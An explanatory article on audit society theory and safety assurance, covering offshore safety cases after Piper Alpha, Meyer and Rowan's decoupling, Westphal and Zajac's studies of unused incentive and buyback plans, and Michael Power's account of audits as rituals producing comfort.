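# Audit society theory and rituals of verification in safety assurance

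## Safety cases, audits and what each can show

Audit society theory is a set of ideas from sociology and accounting research about what happens when institutions come to depend on checking. It is named after *The Audit Society* (1997), in which the British accounting scholar Michael Power described audits as "rituals of verification", checks whose main effect is to produce confidence, whatever they find. The theory bears on safety assurance, the work of giving people grounds to believe that an aircraft, an oil platform or a chemical plant is safe enough to run. Safety regulators rely heavily on documents that companies write about themselves. The most demanding of these is the safety case, and audits are the usual way to check whether a company follows it.

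A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The organization that runs the system writes it, often with help from consultants, and a regulator reads it. In the strictest regimes, the system cannot operate until the regulator has accepted the case. *Safety Cases* (Zotov, 2021), a guide for air accident investigators, shortens a UK Ministry of Defence definition to the evidence plus "the argument that makes sense of the evidence". By that definition, a collection of test reports is not a safety case unless it comes with an argument for how the reports show that the system is safe.

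### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a vehicle's fuel line runs close to a hot exhaust pipe. The designers' *claim* is that fuel leaking from the line cannot reach the pipe. Their *argument* is that leaking fuel can travel only by dripping or spraying. The pipe sits above the line, so drips fall away from it, and a steel shield between the two stops any spray. Their *evidence* is a set of layout drawings, a test in which engineers sprayed fluid at the shield under full line pressure, and an inspector's record that the shield is in place. They also *assume*, for example, that the vehicle stays upright and that no maintenance crew leaves the shield off. A full safety case uses many claims like this one to support a single top claim, that the whole system is acceptably safe.

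Each part of the safety case can fail differently. The evidence may be false because the inspector signed for a shield that nobody fitted. Years later, a crew may reroute the fuel line, which makes an assumption false while the written case remains just as persuasive. The argument may also overlook a path, such as fuel running along a bundle of wires. An omission like this is the hardest fault to spot because it produces no failed test, so the reader has to think of the missing path.

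### From lists of equipment to stated goals

Older safety law was mostly prescriptive, meaning that governments listed what companies had to install and inspectors checked the list. Under goal-setting regulation, the law sets an objective, and the duty holder, the organization legally responsible for the system's safety, must argue that its own arrangements meet it. In Britain the usual objective is to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable". In *Explaining "Safety Case"* (2012), a paper for American regulators, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins explains the leading legal reading of that phrase, under which a company must adopt an effective precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

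A British committee under Lord Robens argued for safety goals over lists of rules in 1972, before the offshore rules that made the argument famous. *Nearing The "Sunny Uplands" of Robens' Self Regulation* (Allison, 1995) repeats one of the committee's examples, which covered 270 accidents on 140 construction sites in 1966. Only 19% of them could be attributed to breaches of the law, so about four in five would have happened even with perfect compliance. Parliament applied the committee's approach to workplaces on land from 1974, but oil platforms stayed under prescriptive rules.

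On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform operated by Occidental Petroleum, and killed 167 men. Vielvoye (1990), reporting on the public inquiry for the *Oil & Gas Journal*, writes that the judge, Lord Cullen, thought the most likely cause was that men on the night shift started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve, and gas condensate leaked from the gap. The platform had a permit-to-work system, and its paperwork should have warned them. Managers took the absence of complaints about the system as a sign that it worked.

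Zotov uses the platform's fire sprinklers to show how a prescriptive rule can backfire. The regulations required water spray over the whole production deck, although much of it could not have sustained a fire. The pumps could lift only so much seawater, so covering everything required fine nozzles, which corrosion kept blocking. Inspectors noted the blocked nozzles and had them repaired, but by the next visit others had blocked. An operator free to choose could have fitted large nozzles where they mattered. Zotov's account puts more of the blame on the rule than Cullen did. By Vielvoye's account, Cullen also faulted Occidental for failing to replace the old pipework and for keeping its diesel fire pumps on manual control during diving work, despite a recommendation to end that practice.

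Cullen also criticised the Department of Energy's inspections of Piper Alpha in June 1987 and June 1988, the second weeks before the fire, as "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". The energy secretary told Parliament that inspectors had found a number of deficiencies, some of which had led to successful prosecutions of Occidental (Hansard, 1990). But inspectors had paid too little attention to how the company managed safety, which Cullen saw as the source of the trouble.

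### The offshore regime

Cullen recommended that every operator should write a safety case and that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated factories and refineries on land, should judge it. The first regulations followed in 1992. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* replaced them and show the arrangement most clearly, although newer rules took over for the open sea in 2015. Under the 2005 regulations, the duty holder is the operator for a platform that produces oil or gas, and the owner for other installations, such as mobile drilling rigs. An operator must send HSE a safety case, normally at least six months before it plans to start operating, and may not start until HSE accepts it.

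The safety case must show that the company's management system will keep it within the law and that the company has proper arrangements for auditing that system. It must also show that the company has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and provided for controlling them. Once the case is accepted, the company must follow the procedures it has described or face prosecution, and it must review the whole case at least every five years. If HSE demands a revision and then rejects what the company submits, HSE can suspend the case, and the installation must stop operating.

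A safety case gets its force from the regulator's acceptance. Allison notes that British chemical plants had been sending HSE safety reports since the 1980s, but HSE did not have to accept them formally. Hopkins found the same gap in American rules in 2012. Companies had to analyze their hazards, but no regulator judged the analysis before operations began.

In the first round, companies submitted 216 cases by November 1993, and HSE had two years to assess them. Allison, who ran HSE's offshore division, admitted that progress was slow until HSE simplified the process. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) records that assessors still sent companies 13 notes about problems that would block acceptance and 575 about problems that might. In response, companies installed or modified equipment and improved the fire protection of escape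 routes.

Cullen had written that a safety case was primarily a way for a company to assure itself that its operations were safe, and only secondarily a way to demonstrate this to the regulator. Wendes (1992), an engineer at BP, quotes the passage in *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment & Preparation of Offshore Safety Cases* and adds that this order of priorities had "been difficult to keep". BP's engineers tried to work out what the regulator would want and shaped their methods accordingly. Wendes also worried that readers might treat the calculated risk figures as authoritative and forget the assumptions behind them.

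That worry applies to HSE's own evidence that the regime worked. From 13 installations, HSE calculated that planned improvements would cut expected deaths from 4 a year to 1.19. Both figures came from the companies' safety cases, so they show that companies had found risks and planned to reduce them, but they can't be used to test independently whether the cases were right. HSE also cautioned that other changes since Piper Alpha had probably contributed to the reduction.

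### What an audit can find

In an audit, someone independent samples records or activities and reports a conclusion about the whole. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates the modern form from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Investors did not run the company, so they needed someone to check on the directors.

Auditors can't inspect everything, so they sample, and the size of the sample limits what they can conclude. If a platform has 1,000 safety valves and 20 are stuck, an auditor who tests 30 at random will find nothing wrong about 54% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one stuck valve, the auditor would have to test about 140. These figures hold only if the auditor picks the valves and tests them directly. If the company picks them, or the auditor reads maintenance records instead, a larger sample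 may not help at all.

Blackmore and Shannon, two HSE auditors, give three examples of misleading records in *Risk-Based Safety Management Auditing* (1995). HSE had by then audited the safety management systems of about 20 offshore companies. On one construction project, its auditors found complete quality paperwork for a fire detection system that nobody had installed. On another, workers had fitted the isolation valves feeding an emergency shutdown system upside down. The system could not function, but the company held a full set of test records for it. In the third case, the records correctly showed that a shift team had completed its training on a gas turbine, but the training took place on the morning after a night shift and the team was too tired to take it in. Blackmore and Shannon chose these examples to promote their own method and don't estimate how common such problems were.

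HSE's team started from what people did at the worksite and traced each fault upward. If a crew ignored the permit-to-work system because senior managers had cut the budget for its training, the team attributed the fault to those managers. At one company, internal auditors had reported high compliance for years, but the team found workers applying permits incorrectly and oil and gas sampling points with their ends left open. The company's managers doubted this result, ran their own review, and then changed how they audited.

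Independence is a matter of degree. The 2005 regulations allow a company's own employees to audit its management system, provided they are independent enough of it to be objective. Outside auditors have a different weakness. Mökander points out that they need the cooperation of the company they are checking to get the evidence.

A financial auditor gives an opinion, with reasonable but not absolute assurance, that a company's accounts contain no serious misstatement. Many people take the auditor's signature as a promise that the company is sound and free of fraud. Accountants call this difference the audit expectation gap. A similar gap appeared offshore in a survey of 1,102 workers for HSE's evaluation. Of those surveyed, 72% felt more confident that somebody was managing the risks because every installation would need an accepted safety case. But more than one in five believed that HSE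 wrote the safety cases, and almost one in four thought they were HSE's instructions to companies. Workers could easily have credited the regulator with knowledge that only the company had.

### Property evidence and process evidence

Zotov offers a complete safety case for a toy aircraft. The maker built it to a quality standard, so small parts are unlikely to break off. If one does, a child is unlikely to swallow it, because the toy is only for children aged three and over. If a child does swallow one, there is a contingency plan. A mother who keeps the toy away from her two-year-old represents the safety management system.

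The opening step relies on *process evidence*, which is evidence about how a system was built and managed, and by whom. The quality standard covers how the maker works, so the reader has to infer that the wheels will stay on. Pulling the wheels off a few dozen toys and recording the force required would provide *property evidence*, which is evidence about the system itself and also includes mathematical proofs and records of past service. Mökander similarly distinguishes audits of what a technology does from audits of how its maker governs and controls the work.

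Property evidence is more direct, but it covers only the conditions somebody tried. Process evidence covers more, since a careful design review may catch faults that no test would trigger, but it also assumes that people who follow the process produce safe systems. The offshore regime uses both. Independent specialists must examine the parts of an installation whose failure could cause a major accident, and test them where appropriate. HSE's own staff moved "away from inspection towards audit", in Allison's words, and spent more of their effort checking whether companies had sound management systems and followed their own procedures. Cullen had given some good reasons for such a change, but it makes the regulator rely more on the assumption that a sound process produces a safe system, which an audit of the process cannot test.

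### When approval carries information

A safety case can be complete and approved but false. A British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006 with an approved safety case that, Hopkins writes, failed to identify the hazards behind the crash. How much a regulator's acceptance tells an outsider depends on how often the regulator would have accepted the case if the system had been unsafe. Suppose a regulator accepts 90% of the cases for safe systems and 30% of those for unsafe ones. Acceptance then triples the odds that a given system is safe. If the regulator accepts 90% of both, acceptance doesn't change the odds, however thorough the procedure looked. In practice nobody knows these percentages, because major accidents are rare and a regulator may go for decades without finding out which of the cases it accepted were wrong.

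The same question applies to any assurance document, which is written to give a regulator or other outsider grounds for confidence in safety. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now write such documents, some because the law requires it.

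## 1977–1983: Formal structures kept apart from the work

Eleven years before the Piper Alpha disaster, the Stanford sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) how an organization can keep a full set of rules and records that has little to do with its daily work, and why outsiders tolerate this. Their thinking grew out of research on American schools. Researchers who watched organizations closely kept finding that staff broke the rules, managers left decisions unimplemented, and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything. These findings conflicted with the standard view that organizations adopt departments, job descriptions and written procedures to coordinate complicated work. If formal structure often fails to control the work, organizations must have some other reason for having so much of it.

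### Rational myths

Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations take much of their structure from the society around them. People get ideas about what a properly run organization has, such as a personnel department or a safety program, from laws, courts, professions and public opinion. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas rationalized myths. They are rationalized because they treat a social purpose as a technical problem and prescribe a way to solve it, and they are myths because people take them for granted without checking whether they work in a particular organization. Such a myth can be true. A safety department may well prevent accidents, but a large company would need to have one even if it didn't.

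An organization that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy, which means that others accept it as proper and don't question its conduct. Legitimacy makes it easier to get loans, customers and government money, and it protects against lawsuits. A building needs No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, even if no one enforces them. Companies also pay for economic forecasts that, in Meyer and Rowan's phrase, no one may "read, understand, or believe". The forecasts reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can point to them to show they acted prudently.

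These structures often interfere with the work. A bus company must serve its required routes even if the buses are empty. General rules fit particular cases badly, so a government curriculum may not suit the students in a given class. Outsiders also make conflicting demands. An organization that refuses to comply loses support, and one that openly admits its structure doesn't fit its work loses the legitimacy it adopted the structure to gain.

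Meyer and Rowan's solution to this dilemma is decoupling, in which the organization keeps its formal structure but lets the work proceed independently of it. Later researchers call this policy-practice decoupling, to distinguish it from means-ends decoupling, in which people follow the policy but it does little to achieve its goal. Managers can decouple by delegating the work to professionals and leaving them alone. They can also define success by activity, so that a hospital's job is to treat patients, whether or not it cures them, and then avoid collecting data on cures. Staff solve practical problems informally, sometimes by breaking the rules.

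Decoupling works only if nobody checks the work too closely. Meyer and Rowan write that decoupled organizations run on a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which staff and outsiders assume that everyone is doing their job and tactfully overlook signs to the contrary. Inspection threatens this logic because it implies that someone may not be competent, and it may put the gap between the formal structure and the work on record. Organizations therefore try to keep inspections few and ceremonial. Outsiders often help, since accepting credentials is easier and less disruptive than checking the work. Piper Alpha's managers relied on something like this logic when they trusted the permit-to-work system because nobody complained about it.

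Meyer and Rowan did not regard any of this as fraud. They thought people who believe in their organization work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well, and they took no position on whether decoupled organizations do better or worse overall. Later researchers were more suspicious. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) distinguish work that treats decoupling as a convenient arrangement, which outsiders choose to overlook, from work that treats it as calculated deception by managers. A safety regulator would need a different remedy for each. Better access to information helps against deception, but does little good if the regulator is choosing to overlook the decoupling.

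### Why organizations grow alike

Meyer and Rowan explained why an organization copies its surroundings. Six years later, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same line of business come to resemble each other. *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) traces the idea to 1979, when Powell saw from an office window at Yale that students who normally wore jeans and bright colors changed their clothes when consulting firms came to recruit.

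In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), DiMaggio and Powell studied organizational fields, which include organizations that make similar products along with their suppliers, customers and regulators. Once a field has formed, managers who are each sensibly trying to improve their own organization collectively make the organizations more alike. The paper gives three mechanisms: coercion, which comes from political influence and the need for legitimacy; imitation, a standard response to uncertainty; and professional norms.

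Coercion, imitation and professional norms all plausibly shape safety documents. Britain's offshore law required every operator to write a safety case and listed what it had to contain. Coercion can also work without an explicit order, as when BP's engineers tried to anticipate the regulator. A company that has never written a safety case may not know what a good one looks like, so the safest course is to imitate one that the regulator has already accepted. Professional norms also make the documents alike, because engineers with the same training use the same methods and consultants who write cases for several operators reuse the same phrases.

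Copying reduces how much a regulator can learn from agreement between documents. If ten operators analyze their explosion hazards separately and reach the same conclusion, the regulator has some reason to believe it. If nine of them borrowed the analysis from the tenth, the regulator has only one analysis, and any hazard missing from it is missing from all ten cases. Copying can also spread good methods with little effort. Resemblance alone doesn't prove that anyone copied, because similar platforms have similar hazards. DiMaggio and Powell held that organizations become alike because practices spread among them, but Boxenbaum notes in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that many later studies confused the order and treated the likeness as the cause of the spread.

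Together, the 1977 and 1983 arguments imply, as Meyer and Rowan expected, that organizations in the same industry will look more alike on paper than they are in practice. The safety cases a regulator reads may therefore be a poor guide to which platform is the most dangerous.

### Plans that companies announced and didn't carry out

Early research on decoupling relied mostly on case studies, because it is hard to observe what hundreds of organizations do behind their policies. The management researchers James Westphal and Edward Zajac found a setting where both policy and practice were publicly recorded. In the 1980s, investors pressed American companies to tie chief executives' pay to long-term results. Many boards responded by adopting long-term incentive plans, which award shares or cash if the company meets its targets over several years. But a board could adopt a plan and never make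 an award under it.

Westphal and Zajac (*Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, 1994) followed 570 of the largest American corporations over two decades and found that a substantial number adopted long-term incentive plans for their chief executives but used them little or not at all. This was more common in companies with powerful chief executives or poor past performance. Early adopters were more likely to use their plans, and later adopters seemed to adopt them for legitimacy.

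Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, tested whether adopting a plan raised a company's share price even if the company did not use it. The 408 large companies they studied adopted 197 plans between 1985 and 1991, and in 102 cases the company announced no awards. For each adoption, they calculated the share price's excess return, which is its gain beyond what shares of similar risk earned over the same days. Over the two days up to and including the day the company mailed the announcement to shareholders, the average excess return was 1.85% for plans that companies used and 2.13% for plans they did not. Roughly a year later the figures were 1.59% and 1.96%, so the initial gains had not reversed. They found no significant difference between the two groups.

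The wording of the announcement mattered more than the awards. Companies that explained how an unused plan would align the chief executive's interests with the shareholders' gained 2.83% over the two days, against 1.37% for other companies with unused plans. Unused plans also seemed to hold off stronger reforms. Shareholder groups wanted companies to stop letting chief executives chair the boards that supervise them. By the study's estimates, the odds of separating the two jobs were less than half as high at a company that had adopted an unused plan in the previous three years as at one that had adopted no plan.

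This supports Meyer and Rowan's claim that organizations get rewards for having a structure, whether or not they use it, and the rewards here came from investors with their own money at stake. It is less clear that the investors deliberately ignored the missing awards. The companies that made awards announced them in the same mailing as the plan, so a careful reader could have noticed when there were none, but might reasonably have expected them to follow later.

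Westphal and Zajac then turned to share buyback plans, in which a company announces that it will buy some of its own shares. Investors usually welcome these announcements. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied 412 companies that adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990. In the five years after adoption, companies bought an average of only 9% per year of the shares they could still buy under the plan. They bought less when the chief executive had more power over the board, based on measures such as how many directors had joined after the chief executive took office. They also bought less when they shared directors with companies that had left their own plans unused, which suggests that decoupling can spread through a field.

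These effects are statistically significant but small. A one-standard-deviation increase in the chief executive's power was associated with a drop of about 0.4 percentage points in yearly purchases, against that average of 9. A buyback plan permits a company to buy shares but doesn't require it to, so some of the shortfall may have been ordinary caution, although the study adjusted for factors such as cash flow and share performance. The incentive plans are better evidence of decoupling, because a plan can't affect anyone's pay if the company never makes an award under it.

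### Where a safety case should come apart from the work

Meyer and Rowan did not expect every organization to decouple. At one end of their range are organizations whose products outsiders can easily evaluate, such as car makers, and at the other are organizations that depend mainly on confidence, such as schools. Customers and governments can inspect each car, and a court can find it defective, but it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. Large companies face close scrutiny of their profits, yet many still decoupled their incentive plans, whose effects investors couldn't easily see. So the theory may be more accurate when applied to individual policies than to whole organizations.

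On that reading, decoupling should be strongest where the goal is vague, success is hard to measure, and outsiders press hard for a visible response. Offshore safety cases meet all three conditions. The goal, to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", leaves much to judgment. Success is hard to measure because major accidents are rare. A platform with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year has about a 98% chance of getting through 20 years without one, and a platform that is ten times safer has about a 99.8% chance, so a clean record does little to show which is safer. Outside pressure is strong because a platform can't operate without an accepted case.

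Some claims in a safety case are easier to test than others. If the case states that a fire pump delivers a certain flow of water, an inspector can start the pump and measure the flow. A company that neglects the pump risks getting caught, so the theory predicts little decoupling between the document and the work. The claim that supervisors check every work permit is harder to test, because crews may behave differently while an inspector is watching. Claims that staff are competent, or that managers put safety before production, are harder still, so the theory predicts the widest gap there.

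Power may matter as well, since Westphal and Zajac found that decoupling was more common where the chief executive dominated the directors who were supposed to provide oversight. The equivalent on a platform would be a safety department whose budget and promotions depend on the production managers it is supposed to restrain. By analogy with the early adopters of incentive plans, companies that assessed their hazards before the law required it should follow their safety cases more closely than companies that began under compulsion. These predictions about safety do not follow from the share-price data, and each would need its own test.

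Meyer and Rowan also warned that an organization can change how easily others can check it. They wrote that American schools once provided specific training, judged by strict standards of efficiency, and later provided a vaguer service, judged by certificates. A safety case can move in the same direction if it replaces the claim that a pump works with the claim that the company has a system for maintaining pumps.

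### When the paperwork does guide the work

The main objection to the theory is that formal structure often does what it is supposed to do. Companies made awards under 95 of the 197 incentive plans in the 1998 study. Offshore operators installed or modified equipment when they wrote their first safety cases, which they had little reason to do if the cases were only for show. The theory also risks explaining nothing, because it can account for either outcome. If the work matches the document, a defender can say that the organization was at the technical end of the range, and if it doesn't, that it was at the ceremonial end. Meyer and Rowan add to this problem by insisting that a product's technical properties are themselves socially defined. The theory is therefore testable only if researchers state in advance where they expect a gap between document and work.

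A few mismatches between records and equipment wouldn't show that a company keeps its safety case apart from the work, since even a company that takes its case seriously will have lapses. A better test would be whether the work changes when the document does. Offshore operators had to review their cases at least every five years, and different platforms would reach that point at different times. Inspectors who had not read the cases could test the same valves and watch the same kinds of job before and after each revision. If the case guides the work, platforms with newly revised cases should improve before the others, mainly on the items the revision covered. If the company is keeping the two apart, the documents should improve while the valves stay the same.

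Another test is whether a company follows the document when doing so is expensive. Suppose a safety case states that production must stop if two fire pumps are out of service. If the company shuts down and loses a week's revenue, that is good evidence that the case controls its decisions, because a company that treated the case as ceremony would rarely do so.

A crew's departure from the written procedure is not enough to show decoupling, because the crew may have found a safer way to do the job. An inspector also needs to see how the company responds once it notices. Managers keep the procedure and the work connected if they correct the crew, or if they check the new method and rewrite the procedure to match. If they notice the difference and change neither, the two are decoupled in Meyer and Rowan's sense.

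## The 1990s: Michael Power's theory of the audit society

Auditing in Britain had mostly meant checking company accounts, but in the 1980s and 1990s it spread to hospitals, schools, universities and police forces. Michael Power, a former financial auditor who taught at the London School of Economics, named this growth in a 1994 pamphlet, *The Audit Explosion*. He developed his account of it in an article, *Making Things Auditable* (1996), and then in *The Audit Society*. His explanation largely reconciles the growth with Meyer and Rowan's prediction that organizations would keep inspections few and ceremonial, because the kind of audit that spread seldom looked at the work itself.

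### Why auditing spread in Britain

In *Second Thoughts* (2000), an essay looking back on the book, Power traced the audit explosion to three overlapping pressures: public sector reform, demands for accountability, and the rise of quality assurance.

The reformers wanted to run public services more like businesses, a program scholars call New Public Management. Margaret Thatcher's governments gave local managers more freedom but also wanted to cut spending and keep control. Auditors let ministers watch services without running them. In a hostile critique, *There is no such thing as audit society*, Maltby (2007) quotes Power's description of audit as "the shadow of hierarchy which saves the appearance of central control".

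The Audit Commission, which began work in 1983, checked local councils and regularly hired private accounting firms to help. Its auditors had to judge economy (spending less), efficiency (getting more for each pound) and effectiveness (achieving what the service was for). Costs are easy to add up, but people rarely agree on how to measure whether a school has achieved its purpose. In *La société de l'audit*, a chapter-by-chapter summary of the French translation of Power's book, Compernolle reports Power's argument that economy and efficiency therefore tend to push out effectiveness. A hospital, for example, can count a month's operations long before it knows whether the patients got better.

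Reformers justified these changes on behalf of taxpayers and consumers, who in their view had put up with professions that judged their own members. Power doubted that taxpayers had much to do with the reforms. The political scientist Vernon Bogdanor quotes his remark that taxpayers and citizens were "mythical reference points" for them in a review of the book, *In checking, we trust* (Times Higher Education, 1997). In the private sector, the demand for accountability came from investors who had lost money in company scandals.

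Quality assurance came from manufacturing, where factories used to control quality by inspecting their products. BS 5750, a British standard first published in 1979, instead covered how a company organized its production. The company wrote down its own objectives and procedures, and its own staff audited whether it followed them. An outside assessor then checked that these arrangements met the standard. As with the toy aircraft, buyers still had to infer that the product itself was good.

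### Control of control

Auditors must decide how many items to check and how thoroughly, and every check costs money. Financial auditors reduced the amount of checking by relying on their clients' internal controls. If a company requires two people to approve each payment, and a sample of payments shows that they do, the auditor can trace fewer payments back to the original invoices. Power called this "control of control", and it is a reasonable shortcut as long as the auditor still traces some payments.

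Outside finance, auditors often had nothing like an invoice to trace. A lecture, for example, leaves no record of how much the students learned. In universities and environmental management, auditors could examine an organization's system for checking itself, but it was harder to test that system against results.

The Cadbury code of 1992, which set standards for how directors should run British companies, raised the same difficulty in finance. It recommended that directors report on how effective their internal controls were, and that auditors review the report. Compernolle points out that this left open whether auditors had to confirm that the controls worked or only that the directors had written a report about them. The first job costs far more than the second, and an investor who reads that the auditors reviewed the report may not know which job they did.

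### A hazard log that scores 98%

Suppose a company stores chemicals and keeps a hazard log, a list of everything its engineers think could cause a serious accident. The log has 100 entries. An auditor checks whether each entry has a person responsible for dealing with it, a date for its next review, and a manager's signature. Ninety-eight entries have all three, so the log scores 98%. The company completes the other two, and the next year the log scores 100%.

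But nobody has noticed that one of the drains would carry spilled acid into a pit where workers keep bleach, and that the mixture would give off chlorine gas. This hazard is not in the log, so there is no missing signature for the auditor to find. If the site has 25 unlogged hazards, the company is properly tracking 98 out of 125, or 78%. If it has 100, the company is properly tracking 98 out of 200, or 49%, and the auditor reports 98% in both cases.

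Finding hazards can also lower the score. If an engineer walks round the site and logs ten new ones that don't have owners yet, the score falls from 98% to 89%, although the company now knows more about its dangers.

The log is still worth having. A hazard with a named owner probably gets more attention than one without, and the audit may have reminded people of two they were forgetting. The auditor could also look for missing entries by choosing ten pieces of equipment on site, asking what might go wrong with each, and checking whether the log lists those hazards. Financial auditors look for unrecorded debts in much the same way, by starting with deliveries and checking that each one appears in the accounts. HSE's offshore auditors also began at the worksite.

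However, an auditor needs to understand chemicals to do this and has no obvious stopping point. Two auditors may also disagree about what counts as a hazard. Checking signatures is cheap, and any two auditors will get the same result. In Power's account, the pressure to make audits affordable and defensible favors checking signatures.

### Rearranging work to leave a trace

Power argued in *Making Things Auditable* that an auditor needs evidence of a kind the profession accepts, and that an organization has to change if it doesn't already produce it. He called the result auditability, meaning that an organization has arranged itself so that an outsider can check it. Organizations can do this without improving, or even affecting, the thing the audit is for.

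Two engineers on the storage site might once have dealt with a leaking valve by talking it over beside the tank. Now they have to fill in a form to satisfy an auditor. Written records can help, since engineers forget and change jobs. But the auditor sees only the form, and so gives full credit to a careless conversation with a complete form and none to a good conversation that nobody recorded.

Auditors also have to accept judgments they cannot make themselves, such as a specialist's estimate of what a company's brand is worth or how much gas its factory emits. The audit is possible if specialists agree on a method, because the auditor can then confirm that the company used it. This check does not show whether the method gives the right answer. The calculated risk figures in offshore safety cases have the same weakness.

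Having an audited system can then matter more than what the system contains. Maltby quotes Power's claim that submitting to audit establishes legitimacy "regardless of the operational substance of audit". The storage company can tell its insurers and neighbors that an independent auditor examines its hazard log every year, and few of them will ask what the auditor looked for.

Auditors have their own reason to prefer written evidence, which is that it helps them defend their work. If chlorine gas injures someone a month after a clean audit, a lawyer may ask whether the auditor was careless. An auditor who completed a standard checklist can show that they did what any competent colleague would have done, while one who walked round the site and relied on experience can offer only their own account. Financial auditors had some reservations, though, and Power noted their complaint that checklists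 restrict professional judgment.

Power's best example comes from his own profession, accounting. The British accounting bodies set up a Joint Monitoring Unit to audit the auditors. The unit had no good way to tell whether a firm's opinions were correct, so it checked whether the firm had followed the profession's rules and documented this. Compernolle writes that small firms, which put less in writing, got poor verdicts for lack of documents, and that the unit then stopped auditing them because of the cost. A small firm may have known its clients well and judged them soundly, but the unit couldn't see that in the files. Power later developed a wider theory about organizations that manage risks to their own reputation.

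### Comfort

Power argued that audits mostly produce comfort. An auditor's opinion is usually short and standard, so readers learn little from it about the organization except that somebody has checked it. Auditors also rarely publish openly negative verdicts. A regulator that relies on audits needs the public to trust them, and a series of damning reports would reduce confidence in the regulator as well as in the organizations.

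Power thought the audit expectation gap, which he called a "political resource", benefited both auditors and regulators. Auditors can charge fees that match the public's high expectations, and regulators can appear to provide a high level of assurance. Maltby objects that this leaves out the people the gap harms, such as employees and creditors who would have acted sooner if the auditors had warned them.

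The gap lasts because nobody knows how much assurance a given amount of auditing provides. An auditor can calculate the odds for a random sample of valves but not for a review of a safety management system, so outsiders mostly have to rely on the auditor's reputation. Power imagined four people who load trucks together and hire a fifth to make sure none of them slacks. They then have to trust the fifth person instead of one another.

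### Why failure brings more auditing

Power described a regular sequence of responses when a company collapses just after its auditors have approved its accounts. It is often hard to say whether the auditors should have seen the collapse coming. Regulators and the profession blame a particular firm or a loophole, which protects the general belief in auditing. They then add rules, and auditors have to keep more records to show that they follow them. The public still expects auditors to catch every fraud, so the next collapse disappoints people just as much and the sequence starts again.

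The storage company could respond in the same way to the chlorine accident. Investigators find that the drain was never in the log. The company could ask why none of its engineers had thought of the drain, but that question is awkward and has no quick answer. It would be easier to require each department head to sign a statement that the list of hazards is complete. At the next audit, the auditor checks for the new signatures and finds all of them.

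The anthropologists Shore and Wright (2026), in *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture*, describe the same response to failures of New Public Management in general. They say people usually blame the workers or the organization's lack of competitiveness, and demand more of the same reforms.

This part of the theory is difficult to test. Auditing can grow after failures because people are reluctant to give up on it or because the new rules fix real faults, and growth alone doesn't show which. Auditors also suffer for some failures. As Maltby notes, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen did not survive its failure to detect the fraud at Enron, an American energy company. Power's claim, however, is about auditing as an institution, which did survive.

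### Decoupling and colonization

Power described two pure types of audit failure. One is decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense, in which part of the organization acts as a buffer and deals with the auditors. The other is colonization, in which the audit's values enter the work and change what people in the organization think is important.

Power found both decoupling and colonization in British universities. When outside reviewers began to assess teaching, universities decoupled by setting up special units to handle them. Research was closer to colonization. The Research Assessment Exercise graded research and influenced how much money each university received, which encouraged academics to publish more, choose prestigious journals, write fewer books and teach less. Bogdanor, drawing on Power's account, adds that editing books, organizing conferences and reviewing other people's work lost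 official value because no one had devised a measure for them.

Doctors had long reviewed one another's cases informally. When reformers arrived, doctors promoted this local, voluntary kind of audit to keep outsiders from imposing another, a strategy Power called reverse decoupling. It only partly worked, because managers' goals still influenced medicine.

According to Power, neither type is ever complete, and colonization is not always a mistake. The government wanted audits to change how public servants thought about money. Offshore operators who improved their fire protection while writing safety cases also let an outside demand change their work. Colonization is a failure only if the audit displaces something more important than what it brings in.

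At the storage site, decoupling might mean that a clerk fills in the missing dates the week before each audit, while the engineers keep a private list of hazards and act on it. The audit wastes the clerk's time but leaves the site as safe as before. Colonization might mean that the engineers have given up their private list and spend their meetings completing entries in the log. They no longer mention vague worries, such as how tired the night shift looks, because a vague worry can't have an owner and a closing date. An auditor who compared the log with the engineers' daily work would find a discrepancy only at the decoupled site, although the colonized site is probably the more dangerous.

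In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) describes the audit society as large-scale means-ends decoupling, in which procedures gradually become ends in themselves.

### Another style of control

*The Audit Explosion* contrasts two styles of control. In the style that was spreading, outside experts assessed work from a distance and after the event, using numbers and often a single measure. This style involved little trust and a good deal of discipline. In the alternative, people inside the organization who knew the work assessed it as it went on, using qualitative judgments and several measures, with more trust, freedom and public discussion.

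At the storage site, the alternative might be a weekly walk round the tanks by operators, engineers and maintenance crew, who argue about what could go wrong and publish the results. They would be much more likely to notice the drain than someone who reads the log in an office. But people who work together every day can also miss the same problem, and too much trust can keep them from seeing it, as it did on Piper Alpha.

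*The System Cannot Fail* (Bruen, 2010), a sympathetic review, stresses that Power accepted the value of monitoring and objected to its excesses. He thought a society that checked everything would be as unworkable as one that checked nothing. He also distinguished audits from traditional inspections, in which an inspector can arrive unannounced and return as often as necessary. This would make it harder to fill in dates on records just before a visit.

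### The critics

In 2000 the *International Journal of Auditing* published *Second Thoughts* alongside two responses to Power's book. Humphrey and Owen (2000), in *Debating the ‘Power’ of Audit*, questioned how he defined auditing, explained its growth, and connected it with performance measurement. They also thought audit could play a more positive role in society than he allowed.

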